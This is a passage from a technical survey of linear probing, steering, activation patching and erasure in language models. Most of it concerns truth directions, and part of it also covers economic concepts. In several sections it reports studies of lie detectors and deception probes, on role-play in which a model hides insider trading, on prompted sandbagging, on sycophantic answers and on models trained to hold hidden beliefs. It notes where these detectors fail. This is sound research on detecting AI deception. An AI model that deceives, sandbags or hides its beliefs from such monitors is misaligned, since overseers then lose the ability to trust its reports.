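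Perfect results can come from such regularities. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers given by a small Qwen model on geography, science or history, then tested each probe on the other two subjects. AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations. The researchers warn that the probes may have learned a surface structure common to the answers in every subject, rather than a general representation of deception. Changing the subject can't rule this out, so the probes would also need to be tested on answers in a different format.

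Real documents also offer fewer clean contrasts. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied judgements of responsibility and blame in invented scenarios and in stories adapted from Reddit. In the invented scenarios, they could decide whether a person had acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm, and could vary most of these facts one at a time. For the Reddit stories, human annotators had to infer the same facts, and could mark them as unspecified when the story didn't settle them. The researchers also kept only the questions on which two experts gave the same judgement, so even the Reddit stories were clearer than real life. They could run the harder test of the probes, on entirely new types of scenario, only with the invented texts. For the Reddit stories, they used a random split.

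Central bank documents have the same problem. In one paragraph, a bank may warn about inflation, note weak employment and leave its decision open, making its stance mixed or unclear. Stance also varies along with the speaker, the date and the state of the economy. A high score on built pairs shows that a probe can detect the concept when little else changes, but not how it will weigh conflicting statements in one paragraph.

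Conversely, a probe that fails a crossed test may still be accurate on real documents as long as the link between words and stance holds. The "inflation" detector might have done well when prices were rising quickly and most mentions of inflation were arguments for higher rates. Once inflation falls to target, officials may mention it mainly to justify cuts, and the detector's output would then be the opposite of their stance.

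## Tests on new tasks and datasets

A probe that works on text written for an experiment may fail on text with a different topic, sentence form or task. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for truth, partly because true and false statements are easy to write and label. Some studies find a truth direction that works across a wide range of material, while others find a different direction for almost every task. The studies define truth and success differently and probe different layers, which explains much of the disagreement.

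### Simple statements and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to separate true from false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The networks still did fairly well on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the experiment and added statements negated with "not". On negated science statements, networks trained only on ordinary statements were right 37 to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy to only 53 to 60%. They concluded that the networks had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data.

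Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data. Each of their main datasets had one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and the models had almost certainly learned enough to classify the statements as true or false. Other datasets contained negations of these statements or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

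Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on the city statements might detect close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so such a probe would classify both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. Training on statements together with their opposites breaks the link between association and truth, and it improved average accuracy on the other datasets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy, which shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain.

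Another test examined whether the probes were only detecting probable text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model assigned to it was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negated versions. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely non-factual text did worse than chance where the correlation was negative, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability. But because every statement in the main datasets was simple and uncontroversial, the tests can't show whether the probes detected truth or common belief.

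### Why negation can reverse a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on a given topic as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau\,p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

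The mean difference between true and false statements is therefore $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If the two directions are at right angles, a mean-difference probe fitted to affirmative statements separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$, so it transfers exactly when $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$.

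| Length of $t_G$ | Length of $t_P$ | Cosine between the two mean differences | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | Reversed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No better than guessing |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Correct direction |

A language model can go through all three stages within a single run. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In the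 middle layers the general direction became dominant, and the probe worked on negated statements too.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The axis separating true from false statements about cities and the axis separating true from false negations of those statements pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned. Bürger and colleagues analysed Llama 3 8B at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction account from that analysis describes a transition rather than a fixed property of the model.

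Bürger and colleagues' remedy, training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, still works at that layer. With this training, ordinary logistic regression reached 94.5% accuracy on held-out topics, about the same as their method, which explicitly estimates $t_G$. Accuracy fell to 70% for logistic regression and 75% for their method on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. On replies from role-playing scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie, logistic regression reached 79% and their method 95%, though this test had only 104 clear-cut replies.

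A hawkishness probe could have the same problem with "The committee sees no case for raising rates", which is dovish but uses hawkish vocabulary. High accuracy on affirmative sentences would not reveal this. A researcher should include negated sentences in training and test probes from several layers on them, because the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy may be a poor choice.

### One truth direction or many?

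Bao and colleagues found that truth directions can be consistent across sentence forms, at least in capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also generalized to sentences joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering.

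They attribute the differences between models to capability, but the choice of layer may also matter. They read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. One would expect partial success at that layer, and a deeper layer might have given better results.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly, using seven datasets ranging from trivia to biology and mathematical word problems. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors was usually below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. Activations also clustered by task, with smaller differences between correct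 and incorrect answers within each cluster.

| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing judged | Statements written by researchers | The model's own answers |
| Training data | Simple statements on six topics | One question dataset at a time |
| Main layer | About 40% of the way through | The last |
| Success means | AUROC above 0.5 | Matching a probe trained on the new task |

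The most important difference is probably what the probes classify. A model has the information to reject "The giant anteater is a fish". When it gets a mathematical problem wrong, it often hasn't computed the right answer, so a probe has to detect signs of difficulty or uncertainty, which may well differ between algebra and trivia. The layer seems to matter less here, since Azizian and colleagues report similar results three-quarters of the way through their models.

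Whether a probe counts as transferring also depends on the standard of success. If a probe trained on other data scores 0.65 on a task where a probe trained for that task scores 0.85, Bao and colleagues would count a success and Azizian and colleagues a failure. Bao and colleagues' probes transferred only modestly to the model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. Among the 80% of its answers that the probe labelled true, 64% were correct.

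A low score on new data can also mean that the new data contain less information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs alone, and a ceiling, the best possible score from the full input. In small transformers trained to combine the results of statistical studies, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was no worse.

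A probe trained on the new task gives a rough ceiling for how well a transferred probe can score. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on lists of five cities. It scored 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists, so most of the signal a probe could read was lost in transfer. For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task scored 0.59 under one prompt, so a failure to transfer there would be weak evidence about whether the truth direction is shared.

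Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced a probe direction nearly at right angles to the one for the statements alone. Yet questions of this kind improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without a question but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with one. The shared direction may partly represent the answer the model is about to give, since the question calls for the same kind of reply in both tasks.

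### Why a low cosine need not mean two concepts

The activations of Azizian and colleagues' main model have 3,584 dimensions. In a space this large, two randomly chosen directions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees, is therefore far more overlap than chance would normally produce, and even 0.2 would be more than chance.

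Probe weights can also differ between datasets even when the concept has the same effect on the activations in both. In the earlier two-number example, the within-class variances were 9 and 1, which gave the Fisher direction (1, 9). Suppose those texts were minutes, and that speeches have the same averages but with the variances swapped. The Fisher direction for speeches is then (9, 1), and its cosine with (1, 9) is 18/82, or about 0.22.

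In this example, the probe trained on minutes also transfers poorly. Its AUROC is 0.93 on minutes but 0.70 on speeches, even though hawkishness shifts the activations identically in both. Training on equal numbers of minutes and speeches would give the direction (1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.81 on each. Low cosine similarity and weak transfer can therefore both occur when two datasets share one concept but have different noise.

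Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare probes with a cosine that takes the variation of the activations into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. The adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Two probes can differ greatly in the weights they give to numbers that hardly vary, which lowers their ordinary cosine but barely affects their scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so the ordinary cosine could be very misleading. For the minutes and speeches, the adjusted cosine on speeches is 0.48,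 about twice the ordinary cosine.

Across pairs of truth datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is partly expected, because if a probe from another dataset gives nearly the same scores as an accurate probe trained on the new data, it must be accurate too. Calculating the adjusted cosine also requires training a probe on labeled examples from the new data, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

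### Variety in the training data

Training a probe on many datasets should help it work on new data if the noise in the truth signal differs between datasets. Ying and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Accuracy reportedly dropped by about 25% on new data when probes were trained on one dataset, but probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly.

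Ying and colleagues wrote statements that were true or false by definition, empirically, logically or within a fictional world, and added examples of ethical and unethical behaviour. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, those where the model changed its answer to agree with the user and those where the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. In the second kind, true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. This labelling partly explains the low score, since a probe for factual truth should not match those labels.

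A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even when probes trained on a single dataset miss it. After removing the general directions, they found directions that worked for one type of truth but were close to chance on others. They propose that truth directions range from general to specific, which would explain why earlier studies found that transfer sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

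However, the joint probe had seen examples from every test domain. Azizian and colleagues ran a harder test, training on six tasks and testing on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. They also found that training on all seven tasks together worked about as well as adding the weights of seven separate probes. A direction that works on every training task could therefore be a sum of task-specific directions, in which case it might not work on a new task. Their seven tasks are far fewer than Liu and colleagues' 40 or more, so the results don't directly conflict.

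Varying the labels can help a probe transfer to new datasets even when it is trained on only one. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate. Each word followed half the correct answers and half the wrong ones, so features such as an answer's length or style could not predict the label. For Gemma-2-2b, this lowered AUROC on TriviaQA slightly compared with an ordinary probe for correctness, from 0.769 to 0.759. But it raised AUROC on HaluEval questions from 0.654 to 0.745, and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, from 0.541 to 0.653. Across the three models, the balanced probes did better in five of six transfer tests. They also read a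 different token from the ordinary probes, which may explain some of the improvement.

These were small neural networks, and they usually beat linear probes trained on the same labels. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the truth signal, but their labels make the task unusually hard for a linear probe. Suppose a model represents the answer's correctness along one direction and the added word along another. The four combinations then form a square whose opposite corners share a label, and no linear probe can separate the two labels. A linear probe succeeds only if the model also represents whether the added word agrees with the answer's correctness.

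Varied training data has limited benefit when the new texts come from a different kind of model behaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with prompts that induced lying, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, whose written reasoning confirmed that their statements contradicted those beliefs. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models. Training a model can also change the direction that represents a concept. In a 70-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it.

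### Choosing which directions a probe can use

Adding training data is one way to remove misleading features. Another is to stop the probe from using them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could lie. They tested them on three new datasets:

- In "insider trading confirm", the model plays a trader who has hidden the use of inside information and is then asked to confirm the denial.
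- In "insider trading report", the trader decides whether to report that use honestly.
- In "sandbagging", the prompt tells the model to do badly on certain tasks on purpose.

The probes scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 respectively. Yoo and Skapars then calculated the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these components scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The components therefore contained the information needed to classify the new datasets, but the role-playing probe combined them in a way that didn't transfer.

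They used a greedy search to find out how well it could have done. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, fitting the weights to role-playing data each time. The search selected between 8 and 15 components. The resulting performance is an upper bound rather than a fair transfer result, because the search used labels from the new dataset to choose the components, although the final scores come from held-out examples.

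They then tried to choose components without those labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that GPT-5-mini rated 6 out of 10, the highest rating it gave, in each of two runs.

| New dataset | Original probe | Chosen by description | Greedy search |
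|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the first dataset but only 25% on the second. On "insider trading confirm", the original probe already performed too well for the comparison to be informative. One of the selected components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly apply in many settings. However, the greedy search also chose a component that mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of projects, so the components that transfer don't always have an obvious meaning. The results come from one model and one training dataset, and the gain on sandbagging is small.

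A component's variance was a poor guide to whether it transferred. The 15 components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe were all among the 41 with the highest variance. For "insider trading report", 8 of the 13 components that the greedy search chose from the full dataset ranked below 50th by variance. Choosing the same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both hard datasets.

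Bhandari and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their Gemma probe on only the strongest directions in the model's TriviaQA activations. With 64 directions instead of all 2,304, AUROC fell only from 0.745 to 0.732 on HaluEval, but from 0.653 to 0.585 on PopQA. With 16, the PopQA result was no longer significantly above chance. Reducing activations to a few strong components can therefore barely affect performance on one new dataset but remove most of the useful signal for another.

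An economist with a few hundred labelled sentences from another central bank could run the greedy search on them. The probe would then depend partly on those sentences, so a fair test of transfer would need documents from a third bank.

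## Experiments that change the activations

Even a probe that transfers to every new dataset might be detecting information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has three numbers, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The first two are both 1 for hawkish texts and −1 for dovish ones, and the third is always 0. The model predicts whether the next word is "raise" or "cut", with log-odds of $2h_2 + 5h_3$ for "raise".

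| Number | Can a probe read hawkishness from it? | Change in log-odds from adding 1 | Change in log-odds for a hawkish text from setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes, perfectly | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Yes, perfectly | +2 | −2 |
| Third | No | +5 | 0 |

A probe on the first number is always right, but that number has no effect on the model's output. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of economic choices, calls such information "epiphenomenal". The third number is useless to a probe because no ordinary text changes it, but adding to it affects the output more than anything else does. Researchers have to intervene on the model while it runs to find out which case applies to a real direction.

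### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and token, replace the activation with the saved one.
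3. Measure how much the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If patching changes the output, the patched activation contains information about the landmark, and later layers use that information. The experiment doesn't test for anything the two prompts have in common, such as being in English.

This replaces all the numbers in an activation, so it doesn't test a probe's direction in particular. To do that, a researcher can swap only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If $d$ has length 1, $h$ is the current activation and $h'$ the saved one, the new activation is

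$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (d\cdot h' - d\cdot h)\,d.$$

A dovish sentence then has the hawkish sentence's score, and the part of its activation at right angles to $d$ stays the same. The score also stays within the range that real texts produce.

When a researcher copies activations from one run into another, the result can depend on the direction of copying. Suppose a model predicts "raise" only when one component detects high inflation and another detects low unemployment. Copying one component's activations from a run that predicts "raise" into a run where both signals are missing has no effect, because the other signal is still missing. Copying either component's activations in the opposite direction breaks the prediction. If either component were enough alone, the results would be reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour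 from those that are necessary to maintain it.

Some models also have backup components, which become active when the usual ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

Researchers sometimes set activations to zero instead of copying them from another prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that this always gives the model activations unlike those it normally computes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared ways of corrupting a prompt and measuring the result, and found that the choice of method can change the conclusion.

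### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction $w$, here of length 1, to the activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\,w.$$

The strength $a$ is relative to the activation's length, so $a = 0.1$ adds a vector one-tenth as long as the activation. The researcher runs the model with and without this vector and compares, for example, the log-odds of "raise" over "cut".

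A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each direction disrupts the model in general. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence $x$, they compare the model's next-token probabilities before steering, $p_0$, and after it, $p_T$, then average

$$\sum_v p_0(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p_T(v\mid x)}$$

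over the sentences. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if steering changes nothing. They compared directions at a side effect between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept. If a model gave two words a 50% chance each, changing the chances to 53% and 47% would produce a divergence of 0.0018, so these are gentle interventions.

### Erasure

Erasure removes the part of the activation along a direction. In the simplest case, with $d$ of length 1,

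$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (d\cdot h)\,d.$$

If a model performs worse after information is erased from its activations, it may have been using that information, but the drop could also have another cause. Amnesic probing is a procedure for distinguishing these cases. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, first check that a probe can predict the property before erasure but not after. They then compare the drop in the model's performance on its own task with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Finally, they add the correct labels back to see whether performance recovers.

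Researchers applied three erasure methods to BERT to remove information about each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when the words were left visible in the input.

| Method | Accuracy after erasing the property | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Nullspace Projection | 8.7% | 4.7% |
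| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Iterative Nullspace Projection repeatedly trains classifiers and removes the directions they use. Removing random directions did even more damage, so the fall to 8.7% is not strong evidence that BERT relies on grammar. The method needed 779 projections, enough to destroy most of the activation whatever they target. Mean projection needed only 41, one for each type of relation. Each removes the difference between the average activation for that type and the average for the rest. LEACE is a closed-form method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

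With the two gentler methods, random removal had little effect, so the drop in BERT's accuracy is good evidence that BERT uses the erased information. The size of the drop is less certain, because both methods reduced a probe's accuracy to 14.3%, close to the 11.4% from always guessing the most common relation, but one lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.6 points and the other by 7.3. Adding the correct labels back raised BERT's accuracy to about 97%, above the original 94.1%, so the labels did more than replace what erasure had removed.

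### The best probe is rarely the best steering direction

A direction that makes a good probe might also be a reasonable choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the regularised family of directions that runs from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the mean difference. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of a question's true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut a restaurant or shop review short, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

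In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had a $\lambda$ close to the average within-class variance, while the best steering directions had a $\lambda$ 10 to 316 times as large. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect at the same level of side effects. Gemma was the most extreme case, since its mean difference barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60) but was among the best directions for steering.

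Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found the range of directions that probed about as well as the best one, and the range that steered about as well as the best one. The steering range lay closer to the mean difference than the probing range did in 59 of the 60, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer towards truth at all.

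A simple geometric account explains much of this. If the output responds only to movement along the mean difference, a direction's effect is proportional to its cosine with the mean difference. In the real models, directions near the best probe had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46. Their side effects were smaller, so they could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this didn't make up for the low cosines. For truthfulness, the account predicts 33 to 38% of the mean difference's effect. The measured effects were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so the account fits Llama and Qwen better than Gemma.

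Sadeghi and Becker also predicted that some intermediate direction would steer at least 10% better than the mean difference on new data. This held for sentiment in all three models, with gains of 27 to 56%, but for truthfulness in none. However, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24. When they used the same texts for probing and steering, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in all six combinations of model and concept. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for steering, since more elaborate directions did not reliably beat it.

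### Carrying directions to another model

The numbers in one model's activations don't correspond in any fixed way to those in another's, so a direction must be translated before another model can use it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without concept labels. Probes and steering directions need different translations. Suppose model B's first number is always twice model A's, and their second numbers are equal. Adding (1, 1) to A's activations then corresponds to adding (2, 1) to B's. But a probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same scores, because B's first number is twice as large.

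If $M$ maps model A's activations to model B's and $N$ maps them back, the steering direction $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$ and the probe $w$ becomes $N^{\top}w$. Translating probes with $M$ instead of $N^{\top}$ made them nearly useless in every pair where Gemma was the target.

With the right translation, translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Translated mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons (six ordered pairs of models for each of two concepts).

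The test of the transfer hypothesis was nevertheless largely inconclusive. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak. By this rule, the probe transferred strongly and the steering direction weakly in only one pair, from Llama to Gemma for truthfulness. Both transferred strongly in two sentiment pairs. The other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the two thresholds.

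The comparison also favours probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When performance was measured as the gap between classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65 to 79% of it and did better than steering in 9 of 12 pairs. These pairs came from only three models, so they are not independent tests. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The results suggest, but do not establish, that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

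### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

An average steering effect can hide many cases in which steering backfires. Joschka Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a mean difference from 250 questions, each followed once by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer. Braun then steered the model on 500 new questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative in about a third of all cases, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

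Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean of all the differences. If some hawkish–dovish pairs are about interest rates and others about bond purchases, their differences may point in different directions, and the mean may fit neither group well. The individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a set had the same length, the average cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

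The other measure is how far apart the two classes lie along the direction of their mean difference, relative to their spread. Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of cases that moved the wrong way. Researchers can calculate both before steering.

Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, adding instructions or worked examples. Some of the resulting directions were almost at right angles to each other, with a cosine of 0.07, yet the directions from every kind of prompt moved 29 to 43% of cases the wrong way. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it comes from one older model and only two-choice questions.

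Braun measured how well the Fisher discriminant separated the classes on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it, where it could have separated almost any labels. Its separation of the classes for behaviours that were hard to steer is therefore only weak evidence that those behaviours were readable but not steerable.

### What lies upstream of a probe

Researchers can also find out where a probe's score comes from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced part of each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, a model that approximates the layer's computation using a few active features at a time. They then traced the probe's score back to the features that contributed to it, and did the same for the model's next token.

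The features that contributed to the probe's score overlapped only partly with those that contributed to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features in Gemma lowered the score by 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In a small Llama model, removing the probe's features hardly affected the score.

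Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms. They selected features for their contribution to the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing those features changed the token. The next token often doesn't depend on whether the passage is toxic, so an unchanged token doesn't show that the model never uses toxicity. The four conditions they compared also didn't include removing random features.

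The features reveal more about what the probes measure. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, one for insults about intelligence and the other for expletives and slurs, although the training pairs were meant to separate toxicity from keywords. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected the subject matter. Another sentiment feature responded to positive superlatives, even inside proper names. The strongest falsehood feature responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the dataset had the form "The capital of France is Berlin".

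### Random directions and null results

A steering effect shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. In the opening example, changing the third number had the largest effect, even though that number was the same for every real text. Erasing a direction, or swapping scores between real texts, gives better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction. Either way, the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of an unrelated intervention of similar strength.

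Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure people and places, and compared the result with a random direction that had the same side effect on neutral text. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The random direction raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

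The same control, a random direction, indicated that steering had not helped the models recall facts. On questions where the model's first answer was wrong but a correct one had appeared in repeated sampling, steering with the tested direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Both probably changed answers where the model had found the wrong and correct options almost equally likely.

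Random controls are less useful when they barely disturb the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break Bürger and colleagues' truth probe into features, in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model told to answer incorrectly. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

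The first comparison supports Tiwari and colleagues' warning that a probe's weights don't identify what the model uses. But removing the random features left the output probabilities almost unchanged, presumably because few of them were active. A stricter control would use random features whose removal changes the model's output on neutral text as much as removing the selected features does.

Steering can have no effect even when the concept is present and the model uses it, because the intervention may be too weak, at the wrong layer or faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) guards against this by first testing whether the method can change an answer at the point where the model gives it. The method failed in all 400 cases, so the researchers called the steering experiment uninterpretable. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, small pushes along a perfectly readable truth direction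 had no consistent effect, but the model already answered truthfully 0% of the time in that setting, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports the most convincing null result, from a study of a Llama model's wrong answers to medical exam questions. A probe could distinguish errors on questions the model usually got right from other errors, but its accuracy of 71.6% was only about 5 points better than always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these errors, on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a bug is unlikely to explain the null result.

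Erasing the direction, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use information along this direction, even though pushing along it doesn't correct mistakes. Liu attributes this to the direction's heavy overlap with one that separates correct from incorrect reasoning in general, so steering cannot target these errors alone. A related probe was still modestly useful for deciding which answers to withhold. On new questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61, better than any of the five standard uncertainty measures Liu tested.

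## Controlled experiments on economic concepts

Economic concepts suit intervention experiments because economic theory often predicts which way a choice should move. If a direction represents uncertainty about a company's future, for example, adding it should lead the model to invest less in the company's shares. Researchers have tested predictions like this for uncertainty, attitudes to risk, patience and generosity.

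### Uncertainty as spread

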